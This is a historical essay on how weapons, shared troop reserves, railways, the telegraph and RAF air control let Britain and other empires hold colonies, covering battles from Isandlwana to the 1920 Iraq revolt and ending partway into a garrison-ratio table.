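On 22 January 1879, about 20,000 Zulu attacked a British camp at Isandlwana in Zululand and killed more than 1,300 of the roughly 1,800 soldiers defending it. The British regulars had Martini-Henrys and two field guns. Most of the Zulu carried spears and had to come within about 30 yards to do much damage, according to The Heritage Portal's *Smoke and Mirrors*.

Lord Chelmsford, the British commander, had marched out that morning with about 2,800 men to look for the Zulu army, but it was behind him. He had not dug trenches or drawn the wagons into a ring, a job he thought would take a week. The officers left in camp put their riflemen in a long, thin line in front of it, and the Zulu went round both ends.

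An older explanation for the British defeat at Isandlwana blames the ammunition supply. The South African Military History Society lists the usual charges, including boxes fastened with many screws, too few screwdrivers, and cartridges that jammed in the breech. According to an EBSCO reference article, nearly every British casualty had run out of ammunition. The story about the boxes is weak. *3 popular myths of Isandlwana 1879 Zulu war* says they had a sliding panel held in place by a single screw. The Heritage Portal quotes two surviving officers, Essex and Smith-Dorrien, who describe gathering bandsmen, cooks and servants to send cartridges out to the line. The complaint about jamming is stronger. In *‘Old Steady Shots’*, the historian Ian Knight agrees that the rifle overheated in long firing but blames most of the resulting trouble on the cartridges. Some companies probably did run short,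 since Essex reported it at the time, but a line so far from its wagons would have been hard to supply however the boxes opened.

Later battles in the same war support the view that poor deployment led to the British defeat at Isandlwana. That night, about 150 men behind improvised walls at Rorke's Drift held off 3,000 to 4,000 Zulu and lost 17 dead. Nine weeks later, at Kambula, about 2,300 British and African troops with six field guns fought some 20,000 Zulu from a fortified camp. They killed at least 785 and lost 29. The Zulu outnumbered them about nine to one, compared with eleven to one at Isandlwana, and neither British force had a machine gun.

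An army with good weapons also needed troops who would hold their ground and use them. At El Teb in eastern Sudan in February 1884, about 1,000 Mahdists routed an Egyptian column of 3,500, killing or capturing most of it. Later that month, 4,500 British troops with six machine guns beat a much larger Mahdist force there and lost 28 dead.

### Adwa, 1896

On 1 March 1896, at Adwa in northern Ethiopia, Italy lost to an army that also had modern rifles. General Oreste Baratieri had about 17,000 men, several thousand of them locally recruited Eritreans. Emperor Menelik II had perhaps 100,000, most of them with rifles, and quick-firing artillery. Baratieri sent his brigades forward by night in separate columns, with poor maps. One column, mainly Eritreans, got far ahead of the rest, and the Ethiopians beat the columns one after another. About 6,000 of Baratieri's men died.

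Because both sides had rifles, the square law applies. At odds of six to one, each of Baratieri's soldiers would have had to be 36 times as effective as an Ethiopian soldier to make the two sides equal. Better maps might have saved more of his army, but they could not have given him an advantage that large.

Churchill wrote that the Ethiopian weapons had come mainly "through French channels". Britain and France had nearly gone to war over Sudan shortly before, so he had some reason to play up the French share. Italy itself had sent Menelik thousands of rifles when it hoped to make him a client.

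### Keeping modern guns out of other hands

Colonial governments understood how much depended on having better weapons than their subjects. In India, the Arms Act of 1878 required Indians, but not Europeans, to have a licence to carry arms. After the rebellion of 1857–58, the British kept nearly all the artillery for their own troops and generally gave Indian regiments older rifles than British regiments had. At Omdurman, too, British troops had newer rifles than the Egyptian and Sudanese troops fighting alongside them.

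The main instrument for Africa was the general act against the slave trade that the colonial powers and several other states signed in Brussels in July 1890. Its arms clauses covered the continent between latitudes 20° north and 22° south, which includes nearly all of tropical Africa. Governments agreed to prohibit imports of ammunition and firearms there, especially rifles and other improved weapons. They could still import arms for their own forces and license individuals who guaranteed not to pass a weapon on. Traders had to put other guns into public warehouses, and officials could release only unrifled flintlock muskets and common gunpowder for general sale. In districts with an active slave trade, they could not release even those.

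The act cited the role of firearms in slave raiding and in wars between African peoples as its reason. That was a real concern, but the clauses also suited the colonial powers, because Africans could still buy guns that fired about once during a charge while governments kept the ones that fired twenty times or more.

European traders and diplomats often let the new weapons reach Africans and Asians, although *Imperialism and War Technology* describes Europeans as very careful to prevent this. Ethiopia lay inside the Brussels Act's prohibited zone for arms, but Italy, which claimed it as a protectorate, had brought it into the Act as a party, and that gave Menelik a legal basis for importing them. Samori Touré, who ruled a large state in the West African interior, bought breech-loaders through Sierra Leone and had his smiths copy French repeating rifles. France fought him on and off from 1882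 and captured him only in 1898. The kingdom of Dahomey acquired mitrailleuses, volley guns of a type that France had used against Prussia. Muscat, in Arabia, was outside the zone, and dealers there shipped rifles towards the north-west frontier of India until the sultan restricted the trade in 1912. By 1920 rebels in Iraq had modern rifles to use against British troops.

Colonial armies' opponents also captured guns in battle. The Zulu took almost 1,000 Martini-Henrys at Isandlwana, by EBSCO's count, and used some of them at Kambula, but still lost. Captured rifles were of little use without practice and a steady supply of cartridges, and making cartridges was harder than capturing rifles. Churchill contrasts the nickel-covered bullets of European troops with the crude ones their opponents fired, which included rough lead balls and bits of telegraph wire. Even where the Brussels Act failed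 to keep rifles out, a ruler supplied by factories usually kept a large advantage in a long fight.

### People who did not gather to fight

The Khalifa could have chosen better ground. On its way south, Kitchener's flotilla passed through the Shabluka gorge, where the Nile narrows to 200 yards between cliffs. Churchill thought a few hundred riflemen on the hilltops and a few field guns in the forts could have closed it. After the first attack at Omdurman failed, Kitchener hurried towards the city because his generals were content to fight any number of men on the plain, but not among the houses.

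A variant of Lanchester's equations shows why an ambush was dangerous even for a column with machine guns. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes this ambush model, which S. J. Deitchman proposed for guerrilla war. One side aims its fire, while the other can only shoot into the area where it thinks the enemy is. The column in the open takes aimed fire from every hidden man, but its own bullets mostly hit nothing, and the fewer men there are in hiding, the fewer it hits. A faster gun increases the column's hits in proportion to its rate of fire, but from a very low base.

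At least 20,000 Mahdists escaped from Omdurman. The Egyptian cavalry chased the Khalifa for two days, then turned back hungry because swamp kept the steamer carrying their food from reaching the bank. The battle had taken five hours, but almost fifteen months passed before a column of 8,000 caught him with about 10,000 followers at Umm Diwaykarat and killed him, with three of its own men dead. An army that size was easier to find than a farmer with hidden grain, or a family that had slipped out of French territory into the Gold Coast to avoid conscription. Machine guns were no use for finding such people, and a district officer needed somebody local to tell him who they were and where they had gone.

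## How did steamships, railways and the telegraph let one reserve cover many colonies?

Better weapons reduced the garrison each colony needed, and faster transport let several colonies share the same soldiers, who could reach any of them in time. Sharing can save far more men than better weapons do, as long as the colonies do not all rebel at once.

### The arithmetic of a shared reserve

A hypothetical empire has ten colonies, each with a 5 percent chance of a revolt in any year, and a revolt takes 5,000 soldiers to put down. If every colony keeps its own 5,000, the empire needs 50,000 men, and in an average year 47,500 of them have no revolt to fight. The empire could instead keep a shared reserve in one place and send troops from it to whichever colony rebels. A reserve of 10,000 can handle two revolts at once, so it fails only in a year with three or more.

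How often that happens depends on whether revolts are independent, meaning that a revolt in one colony makes a revolt in another neither more nor less likely. If they are, the chance of exactly k revolts in a year is

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(10−k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k colonies out of ten. The formula gives 59.9 percent for a year with no revolt, 31.5 percent for one revolt and 7.5 percent for two, which leaves about 1.2 percent for three or more.

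| Shared reserve | Revolts it can handle at once | Chance of failure in a year | Roughly one year in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 8.6% | 12 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1.2% | 87 |
| 15,000 | 3 | 0.1% | 970 |

Better weapons could cut 50,000 men to 10,000 only if they made each soldier five times as effective under Lanchester's linear law, or twenty-five times under the square law. In practice, each colony also needed some troops of its own to guard the treasury and the port until help came. With 1,000 in each colony, the total rises to 20,000, still only 40 percent of the 50,000 needed for separate garrisons.

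Speed matters because soldiers at sea or on the march cannot be used elsewhere. The example assumes that each revolt ties up 5,000 men for one year. If slow transport stretched this to two years, the chance that a given colony was tying up troops at any moment would nearly double, to 9.75 percent, and the reserve of 10,000 would be too small 6.6 percent of the time instead of 1.2 percent.

### River steamers

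According to *Imperialism and Technology*, steam gunboats opened shallow seas and rivers that had been closed to sailing ships. The *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer that the East India Company sent to China in 1840, drew only about six feet of water and carried two heavy guns on pivots. In the Opium War of 1839–42 it attacked forts and junks on the Pearl River below Canton, and towed sailing warships against wind and current. In 1842 steamers helped a British fleet up the Yangtze to its junction with the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. The Chinese government agreed to terms within weeks.

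The British used a small steamer, the *Diana*, on the Irrawaddy, Burma's main river, as early as the war of 1824–26. In November 1885 a flotilla of hired river steamers took about 10,000 troops to the royal capital, Mandalay, in a fortnight, and the king surrendered. Burmese guerrillas then fought on for years where the boats could not reach, and Britain had to deploy more than 30,000 soldiers and military police.

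Steamers could also keep an enemy's forces apart. In 1897 the Royal Niger Company, which governed part of what is now Nigeria under a British charter, attacked the emirate of Nupe with about 500 African soldiers and some 30 European officers. Part of the Nupe army was south of the Niger, and the company's boats patrolled the river to stop it from crossing back, so the column met only the troops on the northern side. The boats were less useful in the dry season, when the upper stretches were too shallow for most of them.

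### Railways

When Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general, planned India's main railway lines in 1853, he argued that they would let a "comparative handful" of British soldiers and officials bring most of their strength to any point in as many days as it then took months, in a passage quoted in Ian Kerr's *Engines of Change*. A few weeks after the rebellion of 1857 broke out, the writer Hyde Clarke told *The Times* that a finished line from Calcutta to Delhi would have delivered troops in 20 hours, compared with about eighty days on foot. Business Standard, which reprints part of his letter, describes Clarke as an early promoter of Indian railways, and his figure seems optimistic. To cover the distance of about 900 miles in 20 hours, the trains would have had to average 45 miles an hour without stopping. At 15 miles an hour, the journey would have taken two and a half days, still about thirty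 times faster than marching.

Some railway planners expected the railways to shrink the army. Marx's *The Future Results of British Rule in India* (1853) quotes evidence that a Colonel Warren gave to a parliamentary committee. Warren expected news from distant districts to arrive in hours instead of days or weeks. Troops could then live in healthier stations further away, and the army could keep fewer depots and lose fewer supplies to decay. The number of soldiers could also fall in proportion as each became more useful.

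The army in India grew as the railways spread. One likely reason is that the government used the extra mobility to take on more work, above all on the north-west frontier and overseas. It built some lines purely for troops. During the Afghan war of 1878–80 its engineers laid more than 130 miles of track towards Quetta in about a hundred days, and by 1891 a tunnel under the Khojak pass had brought the rails to within about 70 miles of Kandahar. Because troops could reach the frontier by train, the army did not have to keep all its men there, but it could also plan for a much bigger war.

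The Sudan Military Railway shows more directly how a railway saved troops. In 1897 Kitchener's engineers laid about 230 miles of track across the desert from Wadi Halfa to Abu Hamed, bypassing a great bend of the Nile and several stretches of rapids. When Kitchener expected a Mahdist attack at the end of that year, he telegraphed to Cairo for British troops, and a brigade came up by rail in January. A second brigade, drawn partly from the garrisons of Gibraltar and Malta, arrived in the summer for the march on Omdurman, and the trains also brought gunboats in sections. Most of the British soldiers left within weeks of the battle, so the large British force was in Sudan for less than a year, and the garrisons that had sent troops got most of them back.

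Rebels could also sabotage the railways. Peasants tore up tracks in Egypt and elsewhere during the revolts after the First World War, according to UCD's *The Irish were Egyptians long ago* (2021). A government that had reduced its local garrisons because it could send troops by train was then worse off than one that had never relied on trains.

### The telegraph

Without a telegraph, a request for reinforcements could take weeks to reach London. News of the rising at Meerut on 10 May 1857 arrived in late June. South Africa had no cable to Europe until the end of 1879, so London learned that the Zulu had destroyed the camp at Isandlwana that January only twenty days later. The first reinforcements from Britain landed in mid-March, so the news took up more than a third of the time between the battle and their arrival.

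By then India had been linked to London by telegraph for almost a decade. Steamers and the Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, had also cut the voyage from as much as six months to about one. Marx had expected steam and rail to cut it to eight days, but they never did. After 1870, therefore, most of the delay in getting help came from assembling and shipping the men, or from persuading ministers to send them.

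### The Indian Army as Britain's reserve

Britain's largest reserve outside Europe was in India. The International Churchill Society dates the reserve's use overseas from 1762, long before steamships, when the East India Company's sepoys helped to take Manila. Jeffery (1981), in *'An English Barrack in the Oriental Seas'*, describes India as a permanent strategic reserve that secured British interests from Suez to the coast of China. The title comes from Lord Salisbury, the future prime minister, who remarked in 1882 that many people saw India as a barracks that could supply any number of troops for nothing. The official reason for the army's size was the threat of a Russian invasion through Afghanistan. Jeffery thinks this threat existed mostly in the minds of British generals. If so, a large part of the army was available for other work most of the time.

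In *Mr Churchill's statement* of February 1920, Winston Churchill, then war secretary, told the Commons that about 75 battalions abroad and 75 at home had kept order in the empire before the war. The battalions at home trained recruits for those abroad and provided a modest reinforcement in an emergency. Churchill called it a wonder that fewer than a quarter of a million white soldiers had controlled more than a fifth of the world's people, and could think of no parallel since the Roman emperors of the second century. His count left out more than 150,000 Indian soldiers, on whom the achievement also depended.

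Britain paid for at least some of the Indian troops it borrowed. Churchill put the number serving outside India on British pay at about 9,000 before the war and 109,000 in 1920. But most of the cost of a reserve comes from recruiting, training and feeding it while it waits, and Indian taxpayers paid for that. Alexopoulou and Frankema report that the armed forces took between 25 and 35 percent of all government spending in India from 1880 to 1930. In 1920 the army cost India about £55 million, which was also Churchill's figure for Britain's own peacetime army that year, excluding temporary commitments. India's spending came to £0.18 for each of its 306 million people, at least twice the military cost per head in Portuguese Africa, although Indians were probably not much richer.

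The £55 million is too high as a measure of India's subsidy to the empire, which is how Alexopoulou and Frankema use it, because the same regiments held India itself and guarded its frontier, and 1920 was an expensive year. They also mention historians who argue that Indians got something back, in soldiers' wages spent at home, cheaper government borrowing and protection for Indian business. But Indians had no say in the arrangement. *The New Departure In Indian Finance*, a Victorian essay, objects that India had to share the cost of British army reforms on which nobody had consulted it. One reform, short service, cut a soldier's time with his regiment from twelve years to six, followed by six in the reserve. India had to replace its British soldiers more often, while the reserve was mainly useful to Britain.

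### Why Portugal needed more men in each colony

A shared reserve saves more men per colony as the number of colonies grows. If the imaginary empire had a hundred colonies instead of ten, a reserve of 50,000 would fail as rarely as 10,000 did for ten. The empire would need 500 reserve troops per colony instead of 1,000, because the number of revolts in a year varies proportionately less when there are more colonies. With only two colonies, the smallest useful reserve is 5,000 men, or 2,500 per colony.

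Alexopoulou and Frankema apply this kind of argument to Portugal, whose empire had about 13 million people in 1913, compared with some 440 million in Britain's. Angola and Mozambique were on opposite sides of Africa with foreign colonies on their land borders, so neither could easily help the other. Between 1904 and 1932 Mozambique usually had only one or two companies serving abroad, each with 118 to 210 men. In August 1914 it sent two to Angola and two to Timor, where they relieved troops who had gone to suppress a revolt against taxes and forced labour. Portugal recruited about 25,000 men in Mozambique to meet the German threat there. Alexopoulou and Frankema judge that, by comparison, moving companies between colonies had more symbolic than practical value.

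Britain pooled its African forces deliberately. In 1896 Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, asked his officials to plan a military police whose men could serve anywhere on the West African coast. This became the West African Frontier Force, which covered four colonies. The King's African Rifles did the same job in East and Central Africa. Frederick Lugard, the West African force's first commander, wanted one central command with the same arms and pay throughout. Pooling meant that a governor had to rely on someone else to send his troops back in time, and the governor of the Gold Coast objected that he would lose control of the soldiers he needed for local trouble.

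Besides defeating revolts, Britain's large reserve may have prevented some. Alexopoulou and Frankema suggest that Britain and France could settle some disputes by threatening to send a gunboat, while Portugal usually could not. In the example, this deterrence would lower the chance of revolt below 5 percent.

Sharing cannot explain all of the difference between the empires. Even if Portugal had pooled nothing and Britain everything, the ten-colony example would give Portugal only five times as many soldiers per colony, far less than the twentyfold gap between the garrison ratios of Angola and Nigeria in 1910. The Belgian Congo fits the argument better, since it had no other colony to draw troops from and kept a large army. French West Africa looks like an exception because France raised troops there for service elsewhere, much as Britain did in India.

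### When the revolts came together, 1919–21

Sharing one reserve among many colonies depends on revolts being independent, and after the First World War they were not. Egypt rose against British occupation in March 1919. In April, riots broke out in Punjab, the Indian province that supplied the most soldiers, and the government imposed martial law. That month the British commander in Egypt wired for reinforcements, and India, whose army normally reinforced other places, asked London to hold four divisions and four cavalry brigades ready in case of war with Afghanistan. The war began in May.

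Sir Henry Wilson, the head of the British army, wrote in his diary in April that he did not have enough troops for "our possible difficulties". In November he counted between twenty and thirty conflicts around the world, according to 1914-1918-online's *Colonial Empires after the War/Decolonization* (2014). Britain had by then begun to withdraw from Syria because of its other commitments, and left the country to France. Churchill's statement of February 1920 shows where much of the reserve had gone:

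| Place | British soldiers | Indian and other non-European soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Constantinople | 9,000 | 14,000 |
| Egypt, beyond the pre-war garrison | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| Palestine | 10,000 | 13,000 |
| Mesopotamia (Iraq) | 17,000 | 44,000 |
| Total | 42,000 | 91,000 |

Ireland, where republicans had begun a guerrilla war, needed another 35,000 men fit for duty, up from 25,000 before 1914. Churchill planned to halve the Middle Eastern garrisons within thirteen months, though he admitted this was optimistic. Then Iraq revolted in the summer of 1920.

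*Field Marshal Sir Henry Wilson* (Callwell, 1927), a biography that prints much of Wilson's diary, shows the shortage week by week. On 18 June Wilson told the Cabinet that he did not have enough troops to carry out its policy in Ireland, Constantinople, Palestine, Mesopotamia and Persia. By 28 July there were 40 battalions in Ireland and 28 in England, besides the Guards. He expected the commander in Ireland to ask for another eight to ten, and nine more if the government declared martial law. That would leave ten in England, of which three were due to go to India and five were Irish and badly under strength. He wrote the next day that none of the bad news would matter "if we had any reserves anywhere".

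Wilson was an Irish Unionist and a habitual pessimist, and his diary is scathing about almost every politician it mentions, so his judgement of the Cabinet needs discounting. The battalion counts are harder to dismiss, and the garrisons Churchill listed for Parliament support Wilson's view that the army was overstretched.

Faster communications did little to shorten some delays. On 15 July Wilson wired from a conference in Belgium that India should send a whole division to Mesopotamia. Although a telegram took only hours, Churchill did not agree until 30 July, fifteen days later. In Ireland, railwaymen were refusing to carry more than about a dozen soldiers on a train, so troops could be a short journey from a rising and still be unable to reach it.

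Many of these revolts had a common cause in the demands of the war. According to The Open University, the war had brought inflation and shortages to Egypt, and Britain had forced many peasants into a labour corps. Punjab had faced especially heavy pressure to provide recruits. Rebels also learned from one another. UCD reports that Egyptian revolutionaries had closely followed Ireland's Easter Rising of 1916, and the Irish watched Egypt in turn. According to COJS's *May 1919 The Partition of Ireland*, the Afghan government took advantage of British difficulties. For these reasons, Gallagher (1981), in *Nationalisms and the Crisis of Empire, 1919–1922*, warned historians against studying any of these crises in isolation.

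In the worked example, the reserve fails more often if revolts share a common cause. Suppose that one year in twenty brings a shock, such as the end of a great war, that raises every colony's chance of revolt to 50 percent. In other years the chance is 2.6 percent, so the long-run average is still 5 percent. A reserve of 10,000 men now fails in about 4.9 percent of years instead of 1.2 percent. The failures are also much worse, because in a shock year five colonies rebel on average, and suppressing them would take 25,000 men. An empire that judged its reserve by the quiet years would not foresee this.

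Wilson wanted to pull troops out of Persia and Constantinople and concentrate them where they mattered most. Ministers resisted, partly because Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, and Lord Milner, the colonial secretary, seemed ready to resign over Persia. But Wilson opposed withdrawing from Ireland, and COJS quotes his warning that giving way there would immediately affect nationalists in Egypt and India. If he was right, giving up one territory to save troops for the others would have made revolt more likely in those too.

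Indian politicians and officials were also less willing to lend their army. In March 1921 India's new Legislative Assembly resolved that the Indian Army existed to defend India and keep order there. Churchill had proposed in January 1920 to relieve the Indian Army by using African soldiers outside Africa, but the Colonial Office argued that they would lack discipline and that arming many more Africans would increase the risk of revolt in Africa. By the end of 1922 Britain had left Persia, recognised Egypt as formally independent and accepted self-government for most of Ireland, partly because it lacked soldiers. It kept Mesopotamia, although Churchill had told the Commons in 1920 that the garrison there cost far more than the country was ever likely to yield in revenue.

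## How did Britain cut its garrison in Iraq by using aircraft?

Britain needed a cheaper way to keep control of Mesopotamia, or Iraq. It chose air control, which made bombing, or the threat of it, the main means of coercion and put an air force officer in command of all the troops in the country. The Royal Air Force (RAF) also wanted the job. It had been a separate service only since April 1918, the army and navy both wanted to absorb it again, and its chief, Sir Hugh Trenchard, needed peacetime work that would justify keeping it separate.

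### Somaliland, 1920

The RAF first tried the idea in British Somaliland, on the Horn of Africa. Mohammed Abdullah Hassan, whom the British called the Mad Mullah, had raided British-protected tribes on and off since the 1890s, and several expeditions had failed to stop him for good. In January 1920 aircraft bombed his forts by surprise, and after several days he abandoned them. The King's African Rifles, the Somaliland Camel Corps and Indian troops then pursued him, while the aircraft scouted and bombed for them. He escaped into Ethiopia and died there the next year. Corum, in *Air Control*, puts the cost of the campaign at £80,000, and Horne, in *The RAF in Command*, at £84,000.

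The low cost impressed ministers, but aircraft were only a small part of the force. The Dupuy Institute's *Iraq Revolt of 1920* (2016) counts 12 aircraft and 3,600 ground troops. Corum writes that the RAF flew most of its sorties in support of the troops. The campaign was also a weak test of whether aircraft could hold a territory, because its target was a single leader who kept his men in forts.

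### Churchill's request

Omissi's *British Air Power and Colonial Control in Iraq* (1990) gives the Iraqi garrison of August 1919 as 25,000 British and 80,000 Indian troops. By early 1920 it was smaller but still cost about £18 million a year. Churchill, then air minister, had already suggested keeping a small infantry force in a fortified camp near Baghdad and using machines to patrol the rest of the country by land, river and air. In mid-February 1920 he asked Trenchard whether he would take responsibility for Iraq. In return, he offered the air force another £5–6 million and said an air officer would command the country.

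Churchill had in mind garrisoning Iraq with aircraft armed with gas bombs and as few as 4,000 British and 10,000 Indian troops. Trenchard's staff planned to use ten squadrons, most of them at Baghdad, with soldiers mainly guarding the air bases.

In June 1920 Churchill told Parliament that the troops in Iraq and north-west Persia cost about £475,000 a week (Hansard, 1920), which comes to £24.7 million a year. The War Office had budgeted £18.9 million, presumably because it expected to bring men home.

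### The revolt of 1920

On 30 June 1920, a British political officer (an official who ran a district) arrested a sheikh at Rumaitha, on the Euphrates, over an unpaid farm loan of about £100. Four hours later the sheikh's men killed the guard and freed him. By the next day rebels had torn up the railway south of the town, and the revolt spread through the middle Euphrates within weeks.

Omissi sees the revolt mainly as a response to British tax policy, led by people who had lost power since the Turks left, such as former Ottoman officers and officials. Corum also blames an Indian style of administration alien to the country, and Britain's failure to keep an Anglo-French promise of self-government made in November 1918. He lists the choice of a Sunni king as another grievance, but Britain chose the king only in 1921. Arnold Wilson, who headed the civil administration, thought the rebels had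 seen how far Britain had reduced its garrison. He also suspected that earlier bombing of defiant tribes had left deep resentment. If he was right about the bombing, air control would rely on a method that had helped cause the revolt.

Haldane (1922), the general in command, explains in *The Insurrection in Mesopotamia, 1920* why such a large garrison was nearly helpless at first. He had 60,200 soldiers in the country, 7,200 of them British, but 26,000 of the total did supply, labour and other non-combatant work. Most of the rest guarded towns, railways and Turkish prisoners. He could send only 3,000 to 3,500 men out to fight, about one in twenty.

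Haldane estimated that the tribes that joined the revolt had 131,020 armed men. He added up their strengths as they joined between 30 June and 30 August, so there may never have been that many in the field at once. His table lists 59,805 rifles. Only 16,630 were modern, enough for one man in eight, and the other 43,175 were old but usable. This estimate was somewhat low, since the army later collected 63,435 rifles in fines, including 21,154 modern ones, but most of the rebels must still have had an old rifle or none. Later writers have exaggerated how well armed they were. Omissi says that perhaps half had modern rifles, and The Dupuy Institute gives 59,805 men with modern rifles, which is Haldane's total for rifles of all kinds.

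Britain sent 19 battalions as reinforcements, with 4,883 British and 24,508 Indian soldiers, but the first did not land until 7 August. By mid-October they had broken the revolt. Aircraft dropped food and ammunition to besieged posts and bombed in support of the columns. Haldane credited them with helping the garrison at Rumaitha to hold out, but he did not believe that aircraft alone could have made determined rebels submit.

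British and Indian casualties came to 2,269, of whom 1,228 were wounded and 426 died in action, of wounds or in captivity. Another 451 were missing and 164 were prisoners. Most of the missing were dead, so total deaths were probably a little under 877 (426 plus 451). Corum's figure of 1,040 "killed and missing" evidently includes the prisoners.

Haldane estimated Arab casualties at 8,450 killed and wounded, which Corum misreports as 8,450 dead. In November 1920 Churchill gave Parliament a similar total and assumed one man killed for every three wounded (Hansard 1920). That would mean about 2,100 deaths, which is probably too few. One rebel sheikh said 2,000 rebel dead were buried at Najaf alone, and Karbala's records add 167, so these two cities already account for that many deaths without counting men buried elsewhere.

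The revolt added perhaps £9–15 million to what Britain spent on Iraq. The £40 million usually given as the cost of suppressing it is Churchill's figure, in Hansard (1921), for everything Britain spent on Iraq and Palestine in the year to March 1921. Palestine accounted for £6.5 million of that, leaving £33.5 million for Iraq. Without a revolt, the garrison would have cost £18.9 million if the budget had held, or £24.7 million at the rate of June 1920.

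After the fighting, British columns went from district to district collecting rifles, and threatened to destroy villages that kept them. Within a year the tribes were rearming, often with better weapons than they had handed in, and Haldane concluded that trying to disarm the country was folly. He preferred to control its water. Half a dozen men in a blockhouse beside a canal regulator could cut off a disobedient tribe's irrigation, and he thought they could also make the tribe pay its taxes. But this method would not work on the Euphrates, where the revolt had begun.

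### The Cairo Conference

Churchill became colonial secretary early in 1921 and took charge of both Iraq and Palestine. He thought Britain could not stay in either if they went on costing £30 million a year. In March he gathered the region's senior British officials and commanders in Cairo. Trenchard came too, and the conference accepted his plan in principle. Scovill, in *The Royal Air Force, the Middle East, and Disarmament, 1919-1934*, describes the main decisions on Iraq:

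- Britain would back Faisal, an Arab prince who had fought on its side against the Turks, as king.
- The garrison would fall to 23 battalions at once and to 12 after October, from the 33 that the government had already planned.
- Levies would take over outlying posts, and Iraq would raise an army of its own.
- Eight squadrons and several companies of armoured cars would work from main bases near Basra, Baghdad and Mosul.

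The conference also gave reasons for the plan that had little to do with Iraq. The RAF needed training for war, its senior officers needed practice in independent command, and Britain wanted an air route to India.

The route also made the squadrons a shared reserve that could fly to whichever country needed them. Moving a squadron between Egypt and Iraq had previously taken two or three months, because mechanics had to take the aircraft apart, ship them in crates and rebuild them. The RAF marked out the route across the desert, partly with a furrow 470 miles long from Amman to Baghdad.

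Aircraft could also move soldiers within Iraq. Two of the eight squadrons had the Vickers Vernon, a twin-engined transport that carried eleven passengers. Hansard (1923) records that the RAF moved more than 300 Indian soldiers 65 miles within 24 hours, when the roads were impassable. This would have taken at least 28 flights with eleven men on each.

### The force in October 1922

Air Vice-Marshal Sir John Salmond took command of the British forces in Iraq on 1 October 1922. Horne gives the date as 1921, but in Hansard (1922) Churchill was still describing the transfer as a plan in March 1922. Scovill takes the composition of Salmond's force from the RAF's own reports:

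- Eight squadrons, about a third of the whole RAF. At a dozen aircraft each, they had nearly 100 aircraft.
- Four companies of armoured cars.
- Two British and six Indian infantry battalions, and an Indian battalion of pioneers, who were soldiers trained in construction work.
- 4,750 levies, most of them Kurds or Assyrian Christians.
- 4,300 soldiers of the new Iraqi Army, which Faisal put under Salmond's command.

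The garrison also included some artillery, engineers and river boats. Churchill intended the infantry to keep order in Baghdad and protect the airfields, "not for the purpose of wandering about the country on expeditions".

Sources disagree about the number of battalions. Horne repeats a claim that Salmond had six Indian brigades, or around twenty battalions, but this is almost certainly a slip for six Indian battalions. Corum says that Britain had replaced all its own soldiers with Indians, but two British battalions were still there, and one stayed until at least November 1926. Churchill caused some of the confusion by saying in 1922 that Iraq had begun the previous year with 48 battalions, when in 1921 he had given that number for Iraq and Palestine together.

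The dated figures fit together as follows:

| Date | Battalions in Iraq |
|---|---|
| Planned before the Cairo Conference | 33 |
| July 1921, planned at Cairo | 23 |
| March 1922 | 9 |
| October 1922 | 9 |
| March 1924 | 4 |
| November 1926 | 3 |

Churchill had hoped to cut the garrison to four battalions by the time the RAF took over, but Turkey still claimed Mosul, and Salmond kept all nine through the winter. In May 1923 Salmond told London that he could spare three, and two more left early in 1924. That March William Leach, a junior air minister, told Parliament that the garrison had fallen from nine battalions to four in nine months (Hansard, 1924).

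Britain went from a planned 33 battalions in Iraq to four in 1924, and it cut 24 of those 29 before an airman took command. Churchill credited these earlier cuts to aircraft and local forces too, and six squadrons were already in Iraq in 1921. But Britain was also dismantling its wartime army, and Iraq had gone quiet, so it would have withdrawn some of those battalions anyway.

### How an operation worked

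An operation usually began when a political officer or an RAF intelligence officer working in the districts reported that a tribe had raided its neighbours, attacked the police or refused to pay tax. Part of the intelligence officers' job was to make sure that pilots bombed the right people. One of these officers, John Glubb, travelled the southern desert by camel and aeroplane from 1922.

The high commissioner, Britain's senior civilian in Iraq, then agreed with the air commander on what to demand of the tribe. British aircraft dropped leaflets on its villages to tell people what they had done wrong and what they now had to do. If they did not comply, the British dropped more leaflets to warn them that bombing would follow.

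The usual bomber was the DH.9a, a two-seat biplane with a top speed of 114 miles an hour that carried 450 pounds of bombs and two machine guns. Early RAF thinking about its use was brutal. In 1921 J. A. Chamier, an RAF officer quoted by Corum, recommended choosing the most inaccessible village of the most prominent tribe and attacking its houses, people, crops and cattle by day and night. According to a draft RAF manual, four or five aircraft could within 45 minutes practically wipe out a full-sized village and kill or injure a third of its inhabitants.

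Salmond came to rely more on disrupting daily life. In a letter of September 1923, which Horne quotes, he explained that aircraft could return every day for as long as necessary to stop people from mending their roofs, ploughing or harvesting, burn their winter stores and attack their livestock, until "the tribesman finds it much the best to obey the government". After a Labour government took office in 1924, the colonial secretary complained that heavy casualties would be hard to defend in Parliament. Later drafts of the manual put more emphasis on warning people and giving them time to leave.

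The action against Sheikh Salim al-Khayun, who lived in the marshes around the Hammar Lake, went almost exactly to plan. In the autumn of 1924 his followers drove off a party of police. On 24 November the government gave him five days to submit. On the 29th airmen warned his village that they would bomb his house the next day, and they bombed it on 30 November and 1 and 2 December. He surrendered on the 5th.

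Scovill, following the RAF's report, says that the bombs destroyed the sheikh's house without harming the villagers or their property. Such reports warrant some caution, because Corum found that the RAF learned to describe air control casualties vaguely.

### Bombing for taxes

In the first years of the scheme, the RAF bombed several tribes that refused to pay taxes. The Colonial Office thought this heavy-handed, but the high commissioner insisted on it because he regarded refusal to pay as defiance of the government. Corum reports that tax compliance later became satisfactory, though he gives no figures.

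Ministers preferred not to discuss the alleged use of aircraft to collect taxes. When Leach praised the air force's work in Iraq in March 1924, another member asked why he had not mentioned "the alleged tax gathering operation". Leach replied that he had thought it unnecessary because the House had discussed the matter so often.

In 1920, trying to collect a £100 debt had required a political officer and a few policemen to arrest a sheikh among his armed followers. Aircraft let the government punish a tribe for not paying without putting an official within the tribe's reach, but somebody still had to assess the tax and collect the money.

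### The garrison ratio

Scovill puts Iraq's population in the early 1920s at about 2.5 million. In the table below, the 1922 and 1924 figures are based on 1,000 men per battalion, which is probably generous, plus an allowance of 3,000 for airmen, armoured car crews and gunners. The last column adds the levies and the Iraqi Army, using their 1922 strength for 1924 as well. Other police are not included.

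| Date and troops counted | British and Indian soldiers | Per 1,000 people | Per 1,000 with levies and Iraqi Army |
|---|---|---|---|
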